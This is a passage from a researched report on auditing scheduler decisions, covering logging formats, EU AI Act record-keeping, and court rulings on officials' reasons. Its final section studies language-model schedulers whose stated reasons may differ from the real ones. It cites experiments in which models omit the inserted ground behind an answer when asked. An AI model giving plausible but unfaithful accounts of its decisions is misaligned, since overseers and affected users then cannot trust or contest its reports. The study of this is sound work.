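A runner is one of the units of work that share a machine. Suppose one machine costs $3.00 per runner-hour and has twice the required memory and four accelerators. Its score is 3.00 × 2 × 0.5 = 3.00, where 2 is the factor for memory and 0.5 is the factor for accelerators. A second machine costs $3.20 per runner-hour and has exactly the required memory and one accelerator. It scores 3.20 and loses, because the lower score wins. These figures let a reader work out that the second machine would have won at any price below $3.00.

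The score always uses the standard on-demand price, even for runs on "spot" machines, which have their own price. The separate price field shows what the company actually pays, so anyone who puts that amount into the formula for a spot run may get the wrong score.

Every rejected machine has a reason code, such as a worse score, recent failures or an exclusion by the operator. A machine gets the code "capacity_capped" either when the cloud provider has none of that type left or when the company has reached its quota for that type. A higher quota would help only in the second case. The exclusion code reflects a human decision, but a reader can't tell from the code alone who excluded the machine or why.

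Each entry also carries two hashes, short fingerprints that identify the exact settings and code. Macrocosmos says these make an entry reproducible, which is true only for someone who also has the settings and code and can use the hashes to confirm that they are the right versions.

Bernstein's *Decision log* describes a more general format, used by a program that routes tasks to AI models. The format records the chosen option, the alternatives with a score and a reason for each, the policies that applied, a confidence value and a plain-language summary. The inputs go into a free-form field, so the format doesn't guarantee that they are complete enough to replay the decision.

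| | Tallam | Macrocosmos | Bernstein |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who asked | Full chain of delegation | Run ID | No fixed field |
| Rejected alternatives | No field | Reason code for each | Score and reason for each, up to a maximum number |
| Policy | Clauses that applied | Hashes of settings and code | Policies that applied, in order |
| Inputs | No session state | Prices and component scores | Free-form |
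| Human intervention | Escalation to a person | Code for operator exclusions | No fixed field |

To pass the replay test, a site could combine Tallam's delegation chain with Macrocosmos' reason codes and version hashes. It would still have to add its own fields to record who made an override, on what authority and why.

### What to store once, and for how long

Bernstein limits the number of alternatives it records so that a fault that makes it consider 10,000 candidates can't fill the disk. Storage is limited, but much of the space is taken up by repeated copies of the same facts. Suppose 1,000 jobs are waiting, each takes up 200 bytes, and the scheduler ranks the queue every minute. One copy of the queue is 200 kilobytes, so saving one every cycle takes 288 megabytes a day, or about 105 gigabytes a year. If each job instead got its own record with a full list of competitors every cycle,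 the records would take up about 105 terabytes a year.

The queue, the free nodes and the forecast therefore belong in one snapshot per scheduling cycle. Each decision can then have a short record with its outcome, reason, any override and a pointer to the snapshot. The site needs to store the policy text only once per version.

If records use pointers, though, deleting one snapshot would make 1,000 decisions impossible to replay, and deleting a policy file could do the same to a year's worth. A reasonable compromise is to copy the deciding facts, such as the nearest competitor's factors, into each record and to keep every policy version as long as any record refers to it.

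Usage data must go back further than the decisions that depend on it. With a half-life of two weeks, a job from ten weeks earlier still counts for about 3% of its original charge. A site that keeps decision records for six months would need more than eight months of usage data to replay the oldest decisions closely. Alternatively, it could store an opening balance for each account and only the charges after that. Replay would then be exact, but nobody could check the charges behind the opening balance.

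When a site deletes old records, it should leave a marker. Tallam points out that readers must be able to tell a missing record from a period in which nothing happened, and that deletion can break the cryptographic links between records unless the site plans for it. Macrocosmos' service doesn't distinguish the two cases. It records only runs for which somebody switched auditing on, and it returns the same error for a run without auditing as for one that never existed.

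Decision records can contain personal data, which is a reason to store less in them. Usage histories show when and how much people work, and the arguments of a tool request may include the full text of an email. The 2026 Singapore Consensus's companion report on AI agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's warning that logs can become targets for attackers because they hold such material.

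Replay doesn't usually require names. A site can replace them with codes and keep the key elsewhere, as long as each person always has the same code. It could also shorten the email entry to "outside address", since clause 7 tests only for that. The reader would then have to trust that the system had classified the address correctly. How much of B's usage A's owner may see is a separate question from how much the site should store.

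### Legal duties and standards

The EU's AI Act imposes logging duties on high-risk AI systems, and most compute schedulers aren't high-risk. A scheduler that applies a written formula may not count as an AI system at all, because the Act's definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, requires a system to infer from its input how to generate outputs. A scheduler built around an optimising solver might count as one, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, includes "search and optimisation" in a list of AI technologies.

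Even then, the system would have to be high-risk. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk areas. For some systems, the classification depends on whether they are safety components. The 2026 amendment excludes systems that serve only non-safety purposes, such as performance optimisation or service efficiency, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. A university's queue would presumably be outside these rules, while a system allocating computing power to an ambulance dispatch service might not be. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the European Commission has issued draft guidelines on the classification.

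Systems that do qualify must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, to monitor the system after its release, and to monitor its operation. These purposes don't include replaying an individual decision. An allocator could therefore log its faults and updates, comply with this part of the Act, and still leave A's owner with no way to find out what would have happened at 0.28.

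Article 19 of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers (the organisations that supply a system) to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. A vendor guide from Flux Point Studios gives the same minimum for deployers (the organisations that use the system), whose duties are in Article 26.

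The amendment postponed these three articles without changing their wording. They apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to those that fall under the product safety laws in Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Even without such a change, those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

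The technical standards that would fill in the details were still drafts in mid-2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 5 June 2026) reported that ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logging, had reached the final draft stage. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes it as a set of common requirements with an information model for logged events. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, went out for comment on 28 May, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date. That would leave companies about six months before the first duties apply.

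VDE, a German technical association, says the European draft covers how to implement logging, how to use risk management to choose which events to log, and which events deployers need for monitoring. The draft is meant to become a harmonised standard, which would let companies following it presume they comply with the matching parts of the Act. It didn't have that status as of the iTeh listing.

The auditability principle in the report by Bengio and colleagues is closer to the replay test, although it has no legal force and concerns agents rather than queues. Under this principle, authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during a task and afterwards. Developers should log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and the plans the agent rejected. Deployers should protect the logs against tampering. When several agents work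 together, the operator of the software that coordinates them should keep the audit trail coherent.

The report also claims that regulators are converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and detailed enough to reconstruct a system's chain of decisions. Article 12 supports the claim about automatic logs better than the other two. It requires automatic recording and a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose, but the purposes it lists for logging don't extend to storing the alternatives a system rejected.

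## The reasons a human assessor must give

An allocator's operator could meet the AI Act's logging rules without telling A's owner why B went first. Officials who ration things by hand have worked under stricter rules for decades. In England and the United States, a planning inspector, housing officer or cabinet secretary can lose in court because the reasons they gave were unclear or weren't the ones they acted on. None of the court cases concerns a computer queue, but in two of the English ones a points formula turned a disabled person's needs into a sum of money, much as Slurm turns the facts about a job into a score.

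### What makes a reason adequate

The leading English statement of the standard comes from *South Bucks District Council and another v. Porter* (2004), a House of Lords decision about a mobile home. Mrs Porter, a 62-year-old Romany woman in poor health, had lived since 1985 on land she owned in the green belt, in breach of planning rules. The council refused to let her keep the home there, but an inspector allowed her appeal. He thought that her serious illness, her lack of another site to go to and her status as a gypsy together amounted to "very special circumstances". The Court of Appeal quashed his decision and called for "a much fuller analysis", but the House of Lords restored the inspector's decision.

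Lord Brown, who wrote the leading opinion, drew the requirements together from earlier planning cases:

- Readers must be able to understand why the official decided as they did, and what they concluded on the main disputed points of law and fact.
- Reasons can be brief. The detail they need depends on the nature of the issues, and a more important decision doesn't call for a higher standard.
- They need not mention every relevant consideration.
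- They must not leave a substantial doubt about whether the official misunderstood a policy or failed to reach a rational decision on relevant grounds.
- A disappointed applicant should be able to judge the prospects of a different application, and unsuccessful opponents should be able to see how the policy may affect later ones.
- Anyone who challenges the reasons must show that the defect genuinely and substantially harmed them.

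The inspector's letter gave adequate reasons. Lord Brown accepted that others might have decided differently, but he saw "no mystery as to what moved the inspector". The inspector didn't discuss whether Mrs Porter's unlawful occupation of the site counted against her, but this was acceptable because it wasn't one of the main issues and the letter set out the site's planning history.

By this standard, "B had the higher score" would not be enough for an owner who disputes A's usage. The contrastive reason, that B's lead on fair-share outweighed A's lead on age and size, would be enough if the site also said how it had resolved the dispute. Saying that A would have tied with a fair-share factor of 0.28 would also help A's owner judge the prospects of a later job.

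However, planning inspectors can be brief partly because their readers already know the issues and the arguments. A's owner has not attended an inquiry and may never have heard of fair-share. A sentence that would satisfy a property developer could therefore fail to explain the decision to a cluster user, unless the site has explained its formula elsewhere.

### Reasons that arrive late

Andrei Ermakov moved to London from Greece and asked Westminster City Council for housing. The council wrote to Greece to check his account and got no reply. In January 1994 it told him that he had made himself homeless intentionally. Its stated reason was that he had accommodation in Greece, it was reasonable for him to stay there, and the council wasn't satisfied that his family had suffered harassment. By June the council had admitted that this reason was inaccurate, and its principal homelessness officer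 gave fundamentally different reasons in a sworn statement. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995), the Court of Appeal refused to let the council defend its decision with the new reasons.

The rule allows some later evidence. According to the case digest *Regina v Westminster City Council Ex Parte Ermakov*, Lord Justice Hutchison would let an official correct a transcription error, supply a missing word or clarify vague language. The purpose of such evidence should generally be "elucidation not fundamental alteration, confirmation not contradiction".

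A court may disregard a true account of why a decision was made if it conflicts with the official records. Local Government Lawyer's *When a decision maker gives retro reasons* describes a committee that approved 25 houses although the relevant policy allowed "no more than about 12". The committee's formal reasons misstated the policy. The trial judge believed the council's evidence that every member had known about the limit, but the Court of Appeal disregarded it because it contradicted the official records. If courts accepted such evidence, officials could wait to hear an objection before settling on their reason.

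When a committee makes the decision, it may also be unclear whose reasons a later explanation gives. In the High Court case *R (Nash) v Chelsea College of Art and Design* (2001), a student had appealed to a committee against her second-year grades. The college's first letter discussed only some inconsistencies in the examiners' records. Days after her solicitors filed a claim, the head of the college, who hadn't sat on the committee, sent a second letter that dealt with her main arguments. The judge held that people can normally assume a chair speaks for the committee, but that once the committee has given its reasons, there must be proof that all its members shared any further ones.

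Another judge would have gone further, treating a planning inspector's witness statement as inadmissible even if it only clarifies the decision letter, in a passage reproduced in Landmark Chambers' *Ioannou v Secretary of State for Communities and Local Government* (2014). The law provides for only one letter, which people can challenge.

American law has had a similar rule since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), in which the Supreme Court held that an agency must clearly disclose the grounds on which it acted. A court judges the decision on those grounds, and the agency's lawyers can't substitute better ones.

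The date of an explanation matters less than the date of the facts in it. A cluster's helpdesk that explains Thursday's queue on Monday is elucidating the decision if it uses Thursday's stored factors and weights, but it may be supplying a new reason if it uses Monday's.

### A reason made to order

Even when an official gives a reason on time, it may not be the real one. In March 2018 the US Secretary of Commerce decided to bring back a citizenship question for the 2020 census. He said the Justice Department had asked for the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, a law against racial discrimination in voting.

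The stated reason was good on paper. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court's majority accepted that the Secretary had considered the evidence and made a choice that was his to make. But the government had at first supplied an incomplete record, and later agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal material. The justices used this and other evidence to put together a different account of the decision.

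The Secretary had begun working to restore the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that voting rights were a reason. His director of policy didn't know why he wanted it but thought it was his job to "find the best rationale". The director first tried to get a request from the Department of Homeland Security and from the Justice Department's immigration review office, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act. The Justice Department's civil rights division showed interest only after the Secretary himself had contacted the Attorney General. Commerce staff contributed heavily to the division's letter, and the Justice Department then declined an offer to discuss other ways of getting the data.

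The majority concluded that the only stated reason "seems to have been contrived" and sent the matter back to the department. It didn't hold that the question itself was unlawful.

The majority kept its decision narrow. It said that officials may have unstated reasons alongside their stated ones, and that courts should not normally inquire into officials' thinking without a strong showing of bad faith. Justice Thomas, joined by two colleagues, thought even this went too far. He wrote that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason, and he feared that opponents could accuse officials of insincerity over almost any policy.

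Like child obesity in the sugar tax example, the Voting Rights Act was a justification that hadn't caused the decision. Nobody could have found this out from the Secretary's memo alone. The justices needed drafts, messages and dates from the months before it.

### Mrs Savva's care budget

The closest precedent for an allocator's score is the case of Rafaela Savva, a disabled woman of 70 who lived alone in a basement flat in London and could hardly ever leave it. Her council, Kensington and Chelsea, had a duty to meet her assessed needs for care. It did so by giving her a weekly sum to buy the care herself, which it set in stages:

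1. Mrs Savva and her social worker filled in a questionnaire, and the answers earned points.
2. A formula called a resource allocation system converted the points into a weekly sum. There was no fixed price per point, because the sum depended on where her score stood among the scores of other people in her group.
3. A panel of two managers compared the result with the social worker's fuller assessment and decided the final budget.

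She went through this twice in 2009. The figures come from the judgments in the High Court's *R (Savva) v Royal Borough of Kensington and Chelsea* (2010) and on appeal in the Court of Appeal's *R (Savva) v Royal Borough of Kensington and Chelsea* (2010), which disagree about one of them:

| | July questionnaire | November questionnaire |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Points | 16 | 22 (Court of Appeal) or 28 (High Court) |
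| Sum from the formula | £82.91 | £112.21 |
| After a first adjustment | £132.56 | £142.02 |
| Final weekly budget | £170.45 | £170.45 |

Mrs Savva's health had worsened and the formula's figure had risen by 35%, yet her budget was the same. The panel had more than doubled the July figure and raised the later one by about half. The December letter gave the sum and explained how she could use it. It came with an assessment that listed her care by the hour, totalling 11 hours and 15 minutes a week. Neither explained why that care came to £170.45, and the council conceded in court that it had given no reasons.

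Her lawyers first argued that the council had to meet her needs in full, so it was wrong even to start from a formula that compared her with other people. Both courts rejected this because the formula only gave the panel a starting point. The High Court judge understood the council's own lawyer to accept that there would have been at least a persuasive argument against a budget based on the formula alone.

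Mrs Savva won on the second argument, about reasons. No statute required the panel to give reasons, but the Court of Appeal held that the common law requires them where fairness demands it. A council that turns a person's right to care into a sum of money must tell that person how it calculated the sum, because otherwise they can't check or challenge it. The council objected that it would be too expensive to write to all of the roughly 5,000 people in its area who received such services. The judges accepted that the burden was real but still imposed the duty.

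They also said it would be enough for the council to list the services, the time it allowed for each and the hourly cost. A reader could already divide £170.45 by 11.25 hours and get an average of about £15.15, but the council had never confirmed a rate, even in its evidence to the court. The council didn't have to explain the formula in every letter if it published a readable account on its website. The panel had to write or approve a document giving the reasons, because a conversation with a social worker would lack the necessary authority and consistency. The council could probably wait for people to ask for reasons, because the court would reject a complaint from anyone who hadn't taken up a timely offer to provide them.

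The High Court judge had compared Mrs Savva to a drug company that was refused a working copy of the model behind a decision by NICE, the body that advises the health service on treatments. Without the model, the company was taking "shots in the dark". The Court of Appeal required less. A published description shows a claimant how the formula works, but the claimant may still need other people's scores to rerun it.

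On the first day of the High Court hearing, the chair of the panel filed a statement saying that the December budget hadn't gone up because the July one had been generous. The judge treated this explanation with caution because it had emerged during the litigation, and he found no other evidence that the panel had thought of it in December. The Court of Appeal later wrote that he had accepted the explanation, which is stronger than what he had said. He ordered the panel to decide again and give reasons. The panel did so, and nobody challenged the new decision in court.

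A list of services and rates, though, would have explained why £170.45 was enough to pay for Mrs Savva's care without showing that the panel reached that figure through £112.21 and £142.02. In the terms used for queues, the list is a justification, and the route through the formula is the causal explanation. Another case, two years later, depended on this difference.

### The £85,000 offer

KM, a severely disabled man of 26, lived with his family in Cambridgeshire. The county council used a table to convert points for a person's needs into a yearly sum, from £455 for one point to £61,000 for the maximum of 55 (about £1,109 a point). It had built the table from the payments it was already making to 260 people, by dividing each payment among the recipient's needs. KM scored 62 points, which was above the maximum, so the council used a second formula that added money for people who needed a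 carer awake at night, two carers at once or a carer with specialist skills.

The council eventually offered £85,000 a year. KM's lawyers asked for £120,000, and a social worker both sides had instructed estimated that what the family wanted would cost £157,000. In January 2010 the council wrote that £85,000 would buy 14 hours of specialist care a day at just under £15 an hour, about £75,000 in total, and leave £10,000 for activities.

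The council had calculated its offer by adding £24,000 from the second formula to £61,000 from the first, although it had appeared to use the calculation above. KM's solicitors spent five months asking how it had reached the figure, and the two sides went through mediation before the council gave a full explanation in June.

The inputs made the confusion worse. KM's mother had stated on a form that the family would provide no unpaid care. The jointly instructed social worker had passed on the family's claim that KM needed paid care for 14 hours a day, without giving his own expert view. The council used both claims in its calculations without saying that it believed neither. If it had allowed for a reasonable amount of help from his mother, the first formula would have given about £46,000 and there would have been no addition. The family could reasonably conclude that the council agreed with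 them about his needs but was refusing to pay the full cost.

In the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of KM) v Cambridgeshire County Council* (2012), Lord Wilson found that the council should have explained, in broad terms, how the two formulas produced the offer, and should have given its own estimate of what carers would reasonably cost. The explanation in June was necessary but didn't make up for the missing estimate. The council therefore owed KM an account of where the figure had come from and why it was enough, which together come close to a rationale.

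The Court of Appeal required a rational link between KM's needs and the payment, but not an absolute mathematical one, according to Mental Health Law Online's *R (KM) v Cambridgeshire CC*. Another digest of the judgment, *KM, Regina (on The Application of) v Cambridgeshire County Council*, quotes the judges as finding it unnecessary in this case to justify the £61,000 mathematically. The Supreme Court added that a council may sometimes give one combined cost for a group of similar services.

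Because of this tolerance, possible double counting went unexamined. The £61,000 already included something for night care, paired carers and specialist skills, because some of the 260 people on whom the table was based presumably needed them. Lord Wilson admitted he couldn't understand how the council separated that part from what the second formula added, but he put the question aside because the total was only a starting point. An auditor checking a scheduler would want to pursue it, since a formula that double-counts does so for everyone.

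KM lost even though the council's reasons had been inadequate. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the council had filed extensive evidence that left no real doubt the offer was lawful. The council's mistakes had probably worked in his favour, and a fresh decision might have given him less. The outcome can be reconciled with Ermakov because the council had added to its original explanation, not replaced it. But KM got the fuller reasoning only after he had applied for judicial review.

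The care cases differ from a job queue in two ways. Mrs Savva and KM had a right to care once the council had accepted their needs, while A's owner has no right to start before B. The care formulas were also only the first step in a process that people finished, whereas Slurm sorts jobs directly by score. The first difference suggests that a cluster's operator owes users less, but the second makes it more important that users can check the arithmetic.

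### Reviewers who award supercomputer time

On many public supercomputers, human reviewers award each project an allowance of computing time, which the site can then use as the project's promised share when it calculates fair-share. EuroHPC, the European supercomputing partnership, has outside experts judge written proposals against published criteria. If A's project came through a programme like this, its fair-share factor of 0.20 depends partly on a few reviewers' judgement of a proposal months earlier. Replaying the scheduler's decision would reuse their award without checking it.

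The judgments suggest what those reviewers would have to write. Suppose A's project asked for two million node-hours and received one million. The applicant would learn about as little from a mark of three out of five as Mrs Savva did from "£170.45 per week". Reviewers following the Court of Appeal's approach would write that they accepted 50 of the 100 proposed simulations at 20,000 node-hours each. To satisfy Porter as well, they would have to explain what was wrong with the other 50, so that the applicant could decide whether to ask again.

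When proposals compete, the assessor should also give the cut-off. A proposal can score four out of five and still get nothing because enough others scored higher, and comments on its weaknesses alone would then mislead the applicant. If several reviewers disagreed and the chair wrote the summary a week later, the applicant would have the same problem as the student at Chelsea, because the chair's account may not match what the panel decided.

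### How people and schedulers compare

A scheduler's main advantage is that it can store its inputs when it makes a decision. People usually write down their reasons after they have decided, and the Savva panel's explanation for December came out only once the case was in court. The stored inputs aren't yet a reason that A's owner could read, but they limit what anyone can truthfully say later about the decision.

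People are better than software at noticing what a form has left out. The Savva panel thought £142.02 was too little, particularly for preparing meals, and raised it. Slurm calculates priority only from the terms in its formula. If job A's results are needed for a thesis due on Friday, no term reflects that, and somebody has to override the priority. A site that wants to give users individual attention has to provide a person they can ask.

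Human assessors often give reasons that say little about rivals. The inspector in Porter had only one home to consider. Mrs Savva's score was ranked against other people's, but a letter listing her services and rates could have been adequate without mentioning the other scores. In a queue, the owner of job A has lost only a place ahead of job B, so reasons that leave out B would be inadequate. The scheduler has both jobs' factors and can easily print the difference.

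Slurm is also more consistent. The Savva panel raised one figure by 106% and another by 52% and arrived at the same budget. That may have been right, and the High Court judge agreed with the council's lawyer that setting a budget is more an art than a science. Slurm would give two identical jobs the same score at the same moment. But if its accounting were wrong, it would repeat the mistake for every affected job, whereas a second official might have spotted it.

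The two differ most in volume. At half an hour per letter, 5,000 letters would take 2,500 hours, well over a year's work for one person. A scheduler that ranks 1,000 jobs every minute assigns 1.44 million places in the queue each day. Nobody could write reasons for all of them or would want to read them. The Court of Appeal's suggestion of giving reasons on request suits a queue better than a council, because software can store the facts for every decision and produce a written explanation for the few people who ask. For job A, the explanation could include the four factors, their weights, the comparison with B and a link to the published formula.

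### Are machines held to a double standard?

Some philosophers think that people already ask too much of machines. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue roughly as follows:

1. People want reasons so that they can judge whether a decision was acceptable and contest it if it wasn't.
2. When a person decides, others accept an explanation in terms of aims, beliefs and considerations. They don't ask what happened in the person's brain.
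3. Human decision-making is itself opaque. People often don't know what caused their choices, and the reasons they give can be inaccurate.
4. An automated decision on the same matter serves the same purposes, so it should meet the same standard.
5. It is therefore a double standard to demand the inner workings of an algorithm. An explanation at the level of ordinary practical reasons should do.

*Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) provides evidence for the third premise. Each of 120 people saw 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the face in each pair they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and sometimes asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

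Participants noticed the switch at the time in only 46 of 354 cases (13%), and in no more than 26% when the count includes people who said afterwards that they had suspected something. Many explained a choice they hadn't made, and some praised details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had. The researchers found no clear difference in how emotional, specific or certain these explanations were compared with the ones people gave for their real choices.

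An assessor who spends a week on a file is in a different position from someone who glances at two faces. The experiment shows that people can sincerely defend a choice they never made, but it doesn't measure how often their explanations of real choices are wrong. Still, it is a good reason to distrust a fluent explanation from a panel chair or a language model when no other evidence supports it.

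The judgments support part of the argument. Nobody asked how the managers on the Savva panel had formed their opinions, and the courts accepted an explanation based on services, hours and rates. They didn't demand a mathematical derivation of KM's £61,000. If that is enough from a human assessor, it is hard to see why A's owner should be entitled to every parameter of a learned model, most of which they couldn't interpret.

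Courts already require officials to give their real reasons. In Ermakov and Department of Commerce, the judges compared the stated reason with letters, dates and drafts, and the officials lost when the two didn't match. Holding a learned model to the same requirement isn't a double standard, even if its reasons are harder to test.

A stricter standard for machines may sometimes also be fair. Printing a formula's inputs takes almost no effort, while each letter from a council takes somebody's time. The Court of Appeal treated cost as relevant, though it didn't excuse the council. One faulty weight can also affect thousands of users before anyone notices. And nobody can question a formula about a gap in the reasons, as a court can question an official, so the facts have to be on record beforehand.

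The argument succeeds against people who demand, on principle, to see the inner workings of every model, but it does not excuse an operator for giving a reason that only sounds plausible. A written formula such as Slurm's largely avoids this problem, because the same few numbers are both the practical reason and the inner workings.

### Public bodies and private clusters

All the officials in these cases worked for public bodies. English courts developed their rules through judicial review, which covers public functions, and the American requirement comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal agencies. A company that rents out GPUs owes its customers what its contracts and the general law require, including data protection law on some automated decisions, but it has no general duty to give the kind of reasons Mrs Savva was owed.

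A public university falls somewhere in between. The High Court was willing to review how Chelsea College had handled a student's grades, though the judge regretted that so much money and time had been spent on a dispute with so little at stake. A job that starts two hours late matters even less. The standard of reasoning in Porter doesn't vary with a decision's importance, but the UK Supreme Court said in KM that judges look more closely at a care decision when it affects someone more profoundly. A court would probably have little patience with a complaint about one night's queue, but it might take a different view if a university's allocator had kept a doctoral student off the machine for a year.

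The operator of a private cluster can choose whether to adopt the standard in the judgments. But if it promises in its terms of service to explain on request why one job ran before another, a customer who gets no explanation may be able to claim breach of contract.

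## When a language model decides, is its stated reason the real one?

An operator that promises to explain its queue will find this harder with a language model than with Slurm's formula, because the model's stated reason may not be the real one. Suppose the model starts job A before job B and writes that A has waited longest. This is true, and B's owner might accept it, but the model may have picked A because the prompt showed that a famous professor owned it.

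A reason is *plausible* if it convinces a reader and *faithful* if it states what caused the decision. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) requires a faithful explanation to identify every causally important factor and correctly describe how the factors relate. "A has waited longest" would therefore be unfaithful even if waiting time had played a part, because it leaves out the professor. A faithful reason can still be a bad one. "A professor owns it" would be faithful but would breach the site's policy. People misreport their reasons too, as the switched photographs showed, but researchers can test a model's stated reasons by rerunning it thousands of times with a single fact changed.

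Most of the experiments concern the *chain of thought*, or *trace*, the text in which a model works through a problem before its final answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from prompt to answer. In the first, the prompt shapes the trace and the trace shapes the answer. In the second, something in the prompt affects the answer directly, and the trace only appears to have led to it. Both routes can operate in one decision. A model might use its trace to work out that A fits into the free nodes, while its preference for A comes directly from the professor's name.

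*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work that found reasoning traces tend to be faithful when a model needs the reasoning to do well. A model probably needs its trace to work out when 40 nodes will be free, because that takes several steps, but favouring a requester for their title doesn't. A trace could therefore be reliable about which jobs fit where and still omit whom the model favoured.

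### A scheduler that writes down its thoughts

Jadhav, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM-Based Reasoning for Multiobjective HPC Job Scheduling*, built an allocator of this kind for a simulated cluster. It runs in a loop:

1. The program writes a prompt with the time, the free nodes and memory, the running and waiting jobs, and a "scratchpad" of all past decisions. The prompt tells the model to balance fairness between users, a short total running time, high use of the machine and the number of jobs finished per hour, without exceeding capacity.
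2. The model returns a "Thought", which gives its reasoning in ordinary language, and an "Action", which is a command to start a job, backfill a smaller one, wait, or stop.
3. A simulator checks the command against the free nodes and memory. It carries out a feasible command, and it rejects an infeasible one with a written explanation.
4. The program adds the thought, the action and any feedback to the scratchpad, and the loop starts again.

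The check in step 3 protects the machine but not the users. If only eight nodes were free, it would stop the model from starting job A on 40 nodes. Once there was room for either A or B, it would accept the model's choice, whatever the reason for it.

Jadhav and colleagues tested OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 on a simulated cluster with 256 nodes and 2,048 GB of memory, using seven workloads of 10 to 100 jobs. The workloads ranged from uniform short jobs to one huge job followed by many tiny ones. The researchers compared the models with two simple rules, first come first served and shortest job first, and with OR-Tools, Google's optimisation software.

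All the methods did about equally well when jobs were alike or the machine had plenty of room, except that o4-mini was noticeably less fair. The differences grew as queues became longer and more varied. With 80 to 100 mixed jobs, the language models reached about 1.4 times the throughput and machine use of first come first served, and still shared the waiting fairly evenly. OR-Tools got up to 1.8 times the machine use, but jobs waited longer. On a log of 100 real jobs from the Polaris supercomputer, both models cut waiting times about as much as shortest job first, though the researchers had to assume the machine started empty.

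These results are promising, but the paper didn't compare the models with a priority formula with backfill, which Slurm offers. First come first served, as the paper describes it, takes jobs strictly in order of arrival, so it's easy to beat. The models were also slow. Claude 3.7 took about 700 seconds to schedule 100 mixed jobs, and o4-mini took about 4,000.

Jadhav and colleagues also claim that their design gives "full visibility into the model's thought process". They support this with example traces, such as one in which the model picks a job and mentions throughput. The traces are readable, but the researchers report no test of whether they are faithful, such as changing a fact that a Thought relied on and checking whether the Action changes too. Visibility is also incomplete with o4-mini, because outsiders can't read the raw reasoning of OpenAI's closed models. The "Thought" from o4-mini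 is part of the answer it writes after that reasoning.

### The same prompt, a different schedule

Sharma and Kunkel (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Workload Mapping and Scheduling*, gave 21 models the same small problem of placing four tasks on three machines. Ten models met all the constraints, and three found the best possible schedule, which takes 9 hours and 20 seconds. Identical prompts sometimes produced different schedules, though Sharma and Kunkel don't report how often. They had set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to 0.5.

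Their scores also show that a clear explanation is little evidence of a valid schedule. They credited 18 models with a clear explanation, including all eleven that broke a constraint. The three models without one had all produced valid schedules. Three of the models that the paper counts as near-optimal reported finishing times below the proven minimum of 9 hours and 20 seconds, so those models must have left out some of the time for moving data.

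Rerunning Slurm once on the stored inputs either reproduces the order or reveals a problem. A language model's output varies, so the operator has to rerun the prompt many times and count how often each order comes up. Suppose the record shows A first, and 100 reruns put A first 62 times. The record is believable, but a record with B first would have been believable too. B's owner lost first place by chance, although the policy didn't call for a random draw. If none of the 100 reruns put A first, the true rate is probably below 3%, and somebody should find out whether the record or the model has changed.

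A temperature of zero reduces the variation. Jadhav and colleagues used it for Claude 3.7 but couldn't set it for o4-mini. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) used a temperature of zero and a fixed random seed, but warns that a model may still not give exactly the same output through different providers. He also suspects that one of his models had changed since an earlier team tested it. A cluster operator who rents a model may therefore be unable to reproduce last month's decisions.

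The scratchpad makes this worse because every prompt contains the thoughts that came before it. If someone reruns a whole night, every prompt after the first different choice will also differ. The operator therefore has to store the exact prompt for each decision, along with the model version and settings. Jadhav and colleagues repeated their schedule of 100 mixed jobs five times and got similar results, but they compared overall measures such as the average wait, which can be the same even when A and B swap places.

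### What models leave out

The simplest way to get a model's reason for a decision is to ask afterwards. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested how well that works. They wrote 50 requests for which three models named one particular item more than 99% of the time on average. For "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century", that item was Einstein. They then inserted a sentence with an instruction to avoid Einstein into the model's reasoning trace. In one version the reason given was extreme, hatred of humans, and in another it was plausible, that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name.

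The inserted sentence worked. Across 45,000 runs, with and without it, the share of lists containing the expected item fell from over 99% to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the version. The trace therefore does affect the answer. The researchers then asked why the item was missing and collected 30,000 replies. This is how often a reply gave the inserted ground as the reason:

| Model | Extreme ground | Plausible ground |
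| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Many of the other replies gave a different reason, such as wanting to cover different fields of science. The rates are somewhat too low because the grader counted a reply only if it restated the ground and attributed it to the model's own reasoning. The 30,000 replies also seem to include runs in which the item had stayed in the list, so the question made no sense. Leaving those out could raise DeepSeek-R1's 35.3% to as much as 63%, but its 5.1% for extreme grounds only to about 7%, so that result holds.

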